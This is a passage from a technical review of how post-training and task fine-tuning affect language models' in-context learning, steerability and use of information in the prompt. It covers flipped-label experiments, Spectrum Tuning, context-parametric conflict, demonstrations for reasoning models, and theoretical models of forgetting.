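Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthens both the ability to learn input-label mappings and the use of semantic priors, but strengthens the use of priors more. The training data could explain both effects, since it trained Flan-PaLM to use demonstrations but also rewarded relying on the usual meanings of labels. The experiment can't show whether Flan-PaLM relied more on the same prior or acquired a stronger one.

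Results from newer models are more favourable to instruction tuning. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) used ICL to detect posts and search results that promote illegal goods and services. With 32 demonstrations chosen for their similarity to each query, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all had higher F1 scores (which balance missed cases against false alarms) than their base versions. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to tuned models keeping to the required labels. This can matter a good deal, since one small Gemma model failed to give an allowed label up to 59% of the time. Because the comparison used 32 demonstrations throughout, it shows that tuned models perform better, but not that they gain more from demonstrations.

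Wu and colleagues then swapped the labels "benign" and "illicit" in prompts for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. The swapped labels worked badly with fewer than 16 demonstrations, but with 32 or more they worked about as well as the normal ones. Flan-PaLM had failed to follow flipped labels with as many demonstrations. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always stop a model from overriding a semantic prior. But Wu and colleagues didn't run this test on the base model, and Mistral may have had a weaker prior about which adverts are illicit than Flan-PaLM had about which film reviews are positive.

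### Answers that vary from person to person

Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B on in-context steerability tasks, such as predicting one person's survey answers. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7, and made no significant difference in nearly all the others. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train chat models on.

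In the same experiment on eight datasets that test general knowledge and ability, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The post-trained models could still use demonstrations to draw on abilities they already had, though some of the improvement may have come from better zero-shot performance.

Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at assigning "foo" and "bar" to two classes, which is task learning, so the difference isn't simply between task recognition and task learning. In that test the demonstrations determine one right answer, whereas a few survey answers leave uncertainty about the next one.

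Post-training affected the loss more than accuracy. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, the loss rose in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, while for Llama it rose in 11 of 25 and fell in 3. On tasks with free-text answers, the loss rose in 117 of 144 comparisons and fell in 2.

A simple example shows how loss can rise without any change in accuracy. Suppose that 70% of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are blue. A model that gives red a probability p has an average loss of

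−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at p = 0.99. Models with these two values of p would both always guess red and be right equally often, but the second would be far too confident. On the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues held out for testing, post-training more than doubled the average loss but lowered accuracy by only about 1%. Much of the increase in loss on those tasks therefore came from overconfidence.

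Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible explanations, none of which they tested:

- Instruction tuning may create very strong priors, which demonstrations cannot easily override. The gap between the base and tuned models should then shrink as demonstrations accumulate.
- Developers may train too heavily on tasks with one correct answer, so the model learns to put nearly all its probability on one option. It should then be overconfident even where it has no prior, as with draws from an unknown distribution.
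- Developers may fit their models too closely to particular benchmarks, which would improve scores on those benchmarks at the expense of other abilities.

Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels fits the first explanation. One of Sorensen and colleagues' own experiments counts slightly against the second. They trained base models on 3,900 sequences of general capability tasks, and the loss on the held-out multiple-choice tasks was the same as after training on an equal amount of data chosen for steerability. But commercial post-training uses far more data, and these sequences, unlike most chat data, contained several examples of each task.

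### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues also developed Spectrum Tuning, a way to fine-tune a base model to follow task descriptions without losing steerability. It works as follows:

1. Choose a source of varied answers, such as one person's survey responses, and start a training sequence with a short description of it.
2. Add several outputs from that source in random order, each with its input if it has one.
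3. Compute the loss on the outputs only.
4. In a fifth of the sequences, leave out the description and the loss on the first output, which the model would have no way to predict.
5. Go through the data once.

For the first output, the model sees only the description, so it minimizes its loss by spreading probability over all the answers that fit, in the right proportions. For each later output, it can also lower its loss by adjusting to the answers it has already seen. Ordinary instruction tuning gives less practice at this because it usually trains on a single response to each instruction. When Sorensen and colleagues trained only on the first output in each sequence, the held-out multiple-choice loss was 3% higher.

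On tasks from new datasets, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in three, fell in two and did not change significantly in ten. With free-text answers, the loss was usually the same as the base model's. Spectrum Tuning therefore avoids the harm from ordinary post-training, but its advantage over the base model is mostly better-calibrated confidence. On the values survey, for example, it lowered Gemma's loss by about 9% but raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

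The method can also repair a model after ordinary post-training. When Sorensen and colleagues applied it to the instruction-tuned models, the models' multiple-choice loss fell from 2.6 times that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models to 8% above it. This took about 39,000 training sequences, so the models had either kept much of their in-context learning ability or could relearn it quickly.

Spectrum-Tuned models performed about as well as base models on general capability tests, but generally worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the method does not yet combine the strengths of both. It also takes the starting values for the representations of two or three formatting tokens from the instruction-tuned model. When Sorensen and colleagues used other starting values, the multiple-choice loss was more than 40% higher.

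### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Comparing a model only before and after tuning can miss changes along the way. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B repeatedly during supervised instruction tuning on three public datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. The prompts replaced demonstrations with information that contradicted what the models had learned, such as altered biographies of real people. In another test, the model had to end the phrase "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of completing the famous quotation.

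When Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on TULU, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Someone who tested only the first and last versions would see a small improvement. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, and scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the peak. Telling the model to prioritize the context did not prevent the decline.

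Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by filtering the training data:

- The model might have memorised facts that contradicted the test prompts. They removed every Alpaca example that named a country or its capital and tested on questions about capitals, but reliance on context still fell.
- Too few training examples might have required context. They kept only the 30% or so of Alpaca examples that came with one, but it still fell. Fine-tuning on SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage always contains the answer, had the same effect.
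- Some contexts might have been redundant because the model already knew the answer. They removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context, and the decline almost disappeared.

In one of their examples, a model can only tell which instrument Emmy played from a passage about Emmy's love of the violin, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from the passage or from memory. A context can also become redundant partway through a response. If the task is to list a country's top scorers, the first name reveals the country, and the model can supply the rest without using the context.

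They explain the rise and fall with a one-layer transformer that reads a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The score for each possible answer is

score = σ_c · v(c) + σ_s · v(s) + σ_r · v(r),

where σ is the attention on a token and v is that token's contribution to the answer's score. Early in tuning, examples that can be answered only from the context have the highest loss, so they have the most influence and raise σ_c. Once the model answers those well, most of the remaining loss comes from examples in which the subject also points to the answer. Attention then moves back towards the subject, because this lowers the loss further. When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, c and s favour different answers, so the probability of the answer in the prompt rises and then falls.

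The proof covers only two training steps and assumes a suitable learning rate and that only the attention weights change. In Llama 2, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in its answers. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence. The explanation also resembles the account of fading in small transformers, where a second strategy removed the small loss that remained after the model learned to use its context.

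Two other papers point to the training data. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models became worse at extracting information from a user's text when the prompt used the chat format. Instructions that depend on such text were rare in the three tuning datasets they examined, so they suggest that models learn to give the user's words too little weight. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models tuned on examples with supporting text relied more on the text they were given, and less on stored knowledge, than models tuned without it. They compared separate models rather than following one over time, so their result does not necessarily contradict the decline that Goyal and colleagues saw on examples with context.

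### A bare claim or a supporting passage

Whether a model follows a false fact in its prompt can depend more on how the fact is worded than on whether the model has been instruction-tuned. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned models false facts either as a single sentence, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball, or as a short passage that described Messi's basketball career and then repeated the claim. The table shows how often each model followed the false fact.

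| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models could evidently still override a stored fact, but they needed more support to do so. For a user who wants correct answers, this is often an improvement. Flipped demonstrations may resemble the single sentence more than the passage, since each one asserts a wrong label without a reason. Pandere and colleagues did not test demonstrations, however. Goyal and colleagues did find a decline with longer passages, but they deliberately varied where the answer appeared, which probably made their passages harder to use.

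Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that most affected whether a model followed the prompt or its memory. The base and tuned models' lists of these heads had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. In the base models, disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt cut the share of answers following it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The tuned models showed smaller effects in the same direction, partly because they followed the single sentence in the prompt less to begin with. Instruction tuning thus seems to change how much existing heads contribute, at least in models of this size.

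The direction of the effect varies between models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that base models generally follow contradictory statements as much as their tuned versions do, or more. But the tuned Qwen3 8B agreed with them 18.1% more often than its base model. For a small Llama 3 model, the result depended on whether the prompt varied the speaker's certainty or the evidence behind the claim.

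### Supervised tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Goyal and colleagues' experiments show that supervised tuning alone can weaken a model's response to contradictory prompts. Sorensen and colleagues compared released models, so their results cannot separate the effects of each training stage.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the methods separately. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each answer expressed one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to favour one side and then tested whether an instruction could make them answer from the other side. There were six values with two sides each, so they trained each model 12 times with each method they used on it.

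All three methods reduced the models' ability to take the other side:

- supervised tuning, on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4
- preference optimisation, on GPT-4.1 mini
- reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on preferences, on Llama 3.1

At first, all the models were good at following instructions to take either side. As training continued, they increasingly chose the favoured answer regardless of the instruction, including on topics not in the training data. Their instruction-following declined later when they answered in their own words.

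The mathematics of preference training shows how a slight preference can become a near certainty. In its ideal form, the trained model gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from π₀. Suppose one answer earns 0.1 more reward than another. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7, and at β = 50 by about 148. In the experiments, a larger β also reduced steerability more after the same number of training steps, for both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. But this does not show which method does the most harm, because the strength of training has no common scale across methods.

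Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were refusing to take the other side or could no longer identify which answer expressed it. They described a value to the model and asked which of the two answers matched it. In most cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed this test. Training only on questions of this kind restored much of the lost steerability and left the model's default answers mostly unchanged.

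These experiments used instructions rather than demonstrations, and their training data favoured one side far more consistently than ordinary post-training data does. They still show that no single method is responsible for the loss. It was also partly reversible, as it was when Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models.

A little evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can preserve more flexibility than supervised tuning. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used both methods to train models to predict the next value of a numerical function from earlier points. Both reduced the error on new functions, but supervised tuning on smooth functions made the model's predictions for the roughest functions less plausible than the base model's. The task is narrow, and the result may not carry over to the much longer reinforcement learning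 that produces reasoning models.

### Do demonstrations help reasoning models?

A reasoning model writes out a long line of thought before it answers. Developers train it to do this largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without demonstrations and warned that the usual few-shot prompts might make it less accurate.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether better demonstrations would solve the problem. They used Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on R1's outputs. For each question, they found the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000 and included them in the prompt with R1's full reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by about 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science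 questions, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%.

They found two causes. Sometimes a model treated the new problem as if it were the one in the demonstration. In one case, the demonstration arranged the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers that were as close as possible, and the new problem used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22. The model copied the step of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18, although this did not satisfy the new conditions. At other times, a model failed to extract a useful method from the demonstration or applied it wrongly.

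Demonstrations helped when the model did not copy from them directly. In Wang, Liang and colleagues' method, the model compares the demonstration's problem with the new one, writes down which ideas carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the demonstration's reasoning. When it also revised its own work, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher on AIME than without demonstrations. The method also beat alternatives that only used more computation on each question, so the demonstrations contained information that the models could use.

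*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to have found the opposite. Worked demonstrations, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", improved accuracy on mathematics in 72% of its comparisons. But without this help, many scores were very low, and the models often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. With five demonstrations, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 6.7% to 33.0%, while an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The demonstrations may therefore have helped mainly by prompting models to reason when they would otherwise have answered immediately.

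*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 128 worked solutions as demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the reasoning models QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 generally improved at mathematics, whereas models without reasoning training were unstable and often got worse. Qwen3 14B's score on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 demonstrations. The two scores with reasoning don't show how the model would do without demonstrations.

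The choice of demonstrations may explain part of the disagreement. Chung and colleagues found that solved problems most similar to the question worked worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, and Wang, Liang and colleagues had chosen the most similar. On a simpler task, classifying banking questions, similar demonstrations worked best. A customer's question that resembles an earlier one probably has the same label, but two similar mathematics problems may need different methods.

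Extra reasoning doesn't always help a model use demonstrations. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tasks about the characters in strings, Qwen3.6 27B scored 0.899 with one demonstration when its reasoning was off and 0.819 when it was on. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way.

### Unfamiliar material in newer models

Outside researchers cannot measure what post-training changed in most commercial models, because developers rarely release the base version. They can only test how well the finished model uses new information.

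Demonstrations can still overcome strong expectations in recent open models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 on images that contradict common knowledge. When asked to count something in these images without demonstrations, the models often gave the correct number almost no probability. With 16 demonstrations, that probability rose sharply, while answers about ordinary images hardly changed. This task is easier than learning a new rule, because the correct answer is visible in the image and the demonstrations may only teach the model to rely on it.

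Demonstrations were less useful in *Absurd World* (2026), where they lowered nearly all models' accuracy on problems whose text changed how the world works. DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without demonstrations but scored between 88% and 98% with them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules. Models that understand new rules from a description may gain little from examples and may be misled by them, like the models that copied steps from similar mathematics problems.

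Accepting a new fact from a prompt seems to be easier. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single source that contradicted their stored knowledge in 94% to 100% of cases, even when their confidence in the stored fact had been very high. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that R1 favoured information in the prompt over what it had memorised, although very long inputs could make it produce nonsensical text.

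Models have more trouble when they need to combine a new fact with knowledge stored during training. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025) includes a prompt that places Paris in a different country. A model can repeat the new country from the prompt alone, but to work out what else would change, it also needs stored knowledge about that country. A model that ignored its stored knowledge whenever the prompt contradicted it would therefore fail at the second task.

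## When does fine-tuning on one task erode in-context learning?

Demonstrations make every prompt longer, which takes more compute, so developers often fine-tune a model until it can do a task without them. The training examples then contain inputs and answers but no demonstrations, so training doesn't reward the model for using them. Afterwards the model can be worse at using demonstrations of other tasks, and sometimes even of the task it has just learned. How much worse it gets depends on which weights change and by how much. Researchers can often recover part of the lost ability, at least if fine-tuning has not gone on for too long.

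### Few-shot scores fall further than zero-shot scores

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on several tasks, one after another. One series contained only classification tasks, another only tasks that need a written answer, and a third both. They then tested the models on four general benchmarks, with no demonstrations (zero-shot) and with five (few-shot). The average few-shot score fell further than the average zero-shot score in all 12 combinations of model and series. The table gives the averages before and after the classification series.

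| Model | Zero-shot before | Zero-shot after | Five-shot before | Five-shot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.2 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.2 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.7 | 45.5 | 56.3 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.9 | 40.1 | 54.0 | 48.1 |

Few-shot scores fell more than zero-shot scores, which suggests that fine-tuning made the models worse at using demonstrations, or at handling long prompts in general. If it had only damaged the skills that the benchmarks test, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts. After fine-tuning, demonstrations lowered Llama 2 7B's performance. On HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four endings for a short passage, its five-shot score fell from 59% to 24%, about chance, while its zero-shot score fell from 58% to 47%.

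A model can also get worse at using information that agrees with its fine-tuning data. In *New News* (2025), as models fine-tuned on news items got better at answering questions about the news from memory, they sometimes got worse at answering when the prompt included the news. Unlike in the experiment with Gemini Nano 1, the decline can't be explained by a contradiction between the prompt and the fine-tuning data. *New News* hypothesizes that too much exposure to the items damages the circuit for in-context learning.

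### A model simple enough to solve

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, by Lee, Sohn and Lee, shows how fine-tuning can damage in-context learning in a model whose errors can be calculated exactly. The task is linear regression, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, with y = θ·x + noise, where θ is a hidden vector of d numbers. The inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the noise has variance σ². Each demonstration enters the prompt as a column (1, x, y), and the query as (1, x, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown answer.

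The model is a single attention layer without the softmax, so it uses raw match scores instead of weights that add up to one. For a prompt Z with N columns, its output is

f(Z) = Z + (1/N) · V Z Zᵀ Q Z.

V is the value matrix, and Q combines the query and key matrices. The prediction ŷ is the last entry in the query's column. For every solution discussed below, it simplifies to

ŷ = (1/N) Σᵢ (v·xᵢ + b yᵢ)(q + xᵢᵀMx),

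where the sum covers the n demonstrations and the query itself, so N = n + 1. The first bracket is what column i contributes, and it depends on a vector v and a number b in the value matrix. The second is how strongly that column matches the query, and it depends on a number q and a matrix M in the query-key matrix.

The few-shot loss on a task is the average squared error (ŷ − y)² with n demonstrations in the prompt, and the zero-shot loss is the same average with none. Pretraining minimises the few-shot loss over many random tasks. Fine-tuning then minimises the zero-shot loss on one target task, θ₀.

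The lowest possible error is σ², and a model that always answers 0 has an error of σ² + θᵀΣθ, where θᵀΣθ measures the strength of the signal. With d = 6, no noise and a signal term of 1, the lowest possible error is 0 and always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

### What each kind of training does to the model

Pretraining with long prompts gives v = 0, b = 1, q = 0 and M = Σ⁻¹. The model multiplies each demonstration's answer by how well its input matches the query, then averages the results. With unlimited demonstrations, this average equals θ·x for any task, so the few-shot error is 0. Without demonstrations, the only column is the query's own, which contains no answer, so the model predicts 0 and its error is 1.

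Fine-tuning all the parameters gives v = cθ₀, b = 1, q = 1/c and M = 0, for any c > 0. In a zero-shot prompt, c cancels and the prediction is exactly θ₀·x, so the error is 0. But because M = 0, every demonstration gets the same match score regardless of its input. The demonstrations add terms that are unrelated to the query and average out to zero, and dividing by N shrinks the query's own term, which held the right answer. As demonstrations accumulate, the prediction approaches 0 and the error approaches 1, even on θ₀. When c = 1, a single demonstration raises the error on θ₀ from 0 to 1.25. Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain network changed in a similar way.

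The third option is to tune only the value matrix and freeze Q, which keeps M = Σ⁻¹. The best v is then θ₀/(d + 4), or θ₀/10 here. The zero-shot prediction is θ₀·x multiplied by xᵀΣ⁻¹x/10. Because this factor varies with the size of the input, the model cannot be right every time, and its zero-shot error is 2/(d + 4) = 0.2. With unlimited demonstrations of a task θ, the prediction is (θ + θ₀/10)·x, so the model follows the demonstrations with only a small bias towards θ₀ from fine-tuning. The few-shot error is 1/(d + 4)² = 0.01 on every task.

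This assumes that b stays at 1. The zero-shot loss does not determine b, because b multiplies the query's missing answer, so Lee, Sohn and Lee choose the solution closest to the pretrained weights. Adding a few-shot loss on the target task does determine b, and its best value with unlimited demonstrations is 0.9. The prediction on the target task is then (0.9 + 0.1)θ₀·x, which is correct. On the opposite task, −θ₀, the prediction is (−0.9 + 0.1)θ₀·x = −0.8θ₀·x, while the correct answer is −θ₀·x, so the error is 0.2² = 0.04. A task of the same strength at right angles to θ₀ has an error of 0.02, so the error rises as tasks become less like the target.

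| Training | Zero-shot error on θ₀ | Few-shot error on θ₀ | Few-shot error on −θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All parameters, zero-shot loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot loss | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot and few-shot losses | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

All the few-shot figures in the table assume unlimited demonstrations. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the pretrained model has an error of 2 after one demonstration, 1 after five and about 0.32 after 20. It therefore needs more than five demonstrations to beat its zero-shot error. Language models usually improve with the first few demonstrations, so the theory is a poor guide to very short prompts. Lee, Sohn and Lee trained linear attention models on this task, with five dimensions and a little noise, and the models' errors closely matched the formulas.

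### Tests on a language model

The formulas suggest that developers could protect in-context learning by not updating the query and key matrices. Lee, Sohn and Lee tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 humanities questions with worked reasoning but no demonstrations, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights. "All parameters" here therefore means additions to the query, key and value matrices. The table shows accuracy on humanities and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) questions.

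| Matrices tuned | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, seven-shot | STEM, zero-shot | STEM, seven-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Query, key and value | 69.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Value | 70.2% | 67.8% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Value, with few-shot loss | 69.6% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Key | 66.4% | 69.1% | 70.8% | 74.1% |

The fine-tuning results all fit the theory. Tuning all three matrices raised zero-shot accuracy on humanities by 5.7 points but lowered seven-shot accuracy by 4.1 points, so demonstrations, which had helped before tuning, now reduced accuracy. Tuning only the value matrix gave a slightly larger zero-shot gain and hurt few-shot accuracy less, especially on STEM. Adding a few-shot loss helped a little on humanities but did much more harm on STEM.

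Other results in the table fit the theory less well. Tuning only the value matrix still lowered few-shot accuracy on humanities by 2.4 points and zero-shot accuracy on STEM by 5.5 points. The theory also implies that changing the keys should be risky, because they help match demonstrations with the query. Yet tuning only the keys lowered few-shot accuracy less than tuning only the values did. Tuning the keys may have changed the model less, since it also improved zero-shot accuracy on humanities by less than half as much.

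The test set had 1,000 questions across four subject areas, too few to conclude much from differences of one or two points. In another test, Lee, Sohn and Lee kept the MMLU questions but asked how many words each contained, with four ranges to choose from. The original model scored 27% without demonstrations, close to chance, so it had probably not learned this task before. With seven demonstrations, value-matrix tuning gave 47.8% and full tuning 46.6%, a difference too small to favour either method.

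### Does the model lose the ability or infer the wrong task?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. A language model that fails at an earlier task after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to do it, or may still have the ability but treat the prompt as a different task. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued for the second explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). They proposed that a language model infers a task from its prompt, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data.

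Their synthetic experiment also used linear regression. They pretrained transformers on a mixture of sequences, some with a hidden vector from a fixed set and others with a new vector from a continuous distribution. The best estimate of the hidden vector for such a mixture is

ŵ = g · ŵ_fixed + (1 − g) · ŵ_new.

Raventós and colleagues compared the two predictors here, ŵ_fixed for remembered tasks and ŵ_new for new ones. The term g is the probability, given the prompt, that the vector belongs to the fixed set.

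Kotha and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only on the fixed set. The models got better at those tasks and worse at new ones. The models could have lost the method behind ŵ_new, or g could have become too high. If g became too high, the damage should be greatest for new tasks that look most like those in the fixed set, and Kotha and colleagues found that it was.

They tested the idea further with a method they call conjugate prompting, which moves a prompt away from the fine-tuning distribution without changing the ability it requires. They multiplied every answer in the demonstrations by a constant, ran the model, and divided its prediction by the same constant. Suppose, in one dimension, that the fixed set contains only 1 and −1 and the true value is 1.1. A fine-tuned model may treat this as 1. If the answers are tripled, the demonstrations fit 3.3, which is far from both stored values.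 A model that can still learn new tasks will then predict 3.3x, and dividing by three gives the correct 1.1x. Rescaling recovered part of the lost performance. No stored vector could have supplied these answers, so some of the ability to learn new tasks must have survived fine-tuning.

With language models, they used translation for the same purpose, since most fine-tuning data is in English. Their prompts contained demonstrations of one task and a query that also looked like an instruction to do something else. Instruction-tuned models followed the demonstrations less often than their base models did, but translating the prompts into other languages reduced the difference. Recovering an ability this way is good evidence that it still exists, but a partial recovery is harder to interpret, because the translated prompt may be more difficult or fine-tuning may have destroyed some of the ability.

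Jiang and colleagues looked inside their models for abilities that had survived fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they extracted each benchmark's function vector, which represents the task. Adding HellaSwag's vector to the fine-tuned model's activations raised its HellaSwag score by 7.3 points on average in one series. Subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned raised one HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. For each result with an added vector, they reported the best of five layers, so the recovery looks somewhat larger than it would with a layer chosen in advance.

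Some abilities also came back without any intervention. After two tasks in one series, Llama 2 7B's score at counting objects had fallen to 67% of its original value, but after two more tasks it had risen to 122%. The model is unlikely to have lost this skill completely and then relearned it from unrelated tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new task functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

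The function vector experiment shows that the model can still do a task once the task has been identified for it. Normally the model has to identify the task from demonstrations, but the added function vector replaces that step. The model's ability to do this step, which is a large part of in-context learning, may still be damaged. Kotha and colleagues' regression experiment is better evidence that in-context learning survives, because the model still had to work out the task from the demonstrations.

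Research on other kinds of forgetting also distinguishes losing knowledge from losing the ability to use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt a model's ability to apply what it knows to an old one, even when the knowledge remains. Brief training on a few old examples can then restore performance. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge is gone or only inaccessible.

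### Suppressed first, lost later

Fine-tuning can bypass an ability early on and erase it later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. In their main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like six ways of writing the same phrase. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three, so the models only had to stop using half of the rules they had learned.

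They soon did. But when the discarded expansions appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still interpret them and predict the next token almost as well as the best possible predictor. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

The models stopped producing the discarded expansions after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They lost the ability to interpret the expansions after a time proportional to 1/η², so halving the learning rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. The two patterns match steady and random movement of the weights. A steady push in one direction moves a weight by about ηt after t steps, so the time needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. Random pushes that partly cancel move it by about η√t, so the time is proportional to 1/η².

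Luo and colleagues conclude that models lose the old ability because of random drift in the weights, not continued pressure to suppress it. When they changed the loss so that this pressure stopped once a discarded expansion had become unlikely enough, the models lost the ability on the same schedule. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of the ability. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could make it happen sooner. A penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' small transformers, so this kind of penalty may help in-context learning when a model is trained from scratch but harm it during fine-tuning.

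The same order of events appeared with natural language. After pretraining on English and French, an eight-layer transformer fine-tuned only on English stopped producing French well before step 100. Until about step 100, adding French back to the training data restored its French output immediately. Later, the model relearned French much less easily, and French text in its context barely helped it predict what came next. The number of steps will differ for larger models, and in two small Qwen coding models Luo and colleagues saw the two stages separate only in some cases. Their tests measured whether a model could interpret familiar patterns in its context, not whether it could learn a new rule from demonstrations.

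### Does longer pretraining make the damage worse?

Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile during fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one from 2.3 trillion, and no better than the one from 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one.

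To study the cause, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise increased perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. Past a certain point, this sensitivity outweighed the benefit of the extra tokens, so the noisy model got worse even though the model without noise improved. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model also learned the new task less well.

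Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, the strongest first. Each new feature improves the network but also gives noise another way to disturb it. If σₙ is the strength of the n-th feature, d the number of dimensions and γ² the variance of the noise, learning that feature changes the noisy network's loss by at least

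(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ.

Once σₙ falls below 2dγ², each further feature makes the noisy network worse. Real fine-tuning is not random noise, but the paper proves a similar result for fine-tuning the same network on a task that differs enough from the old one.

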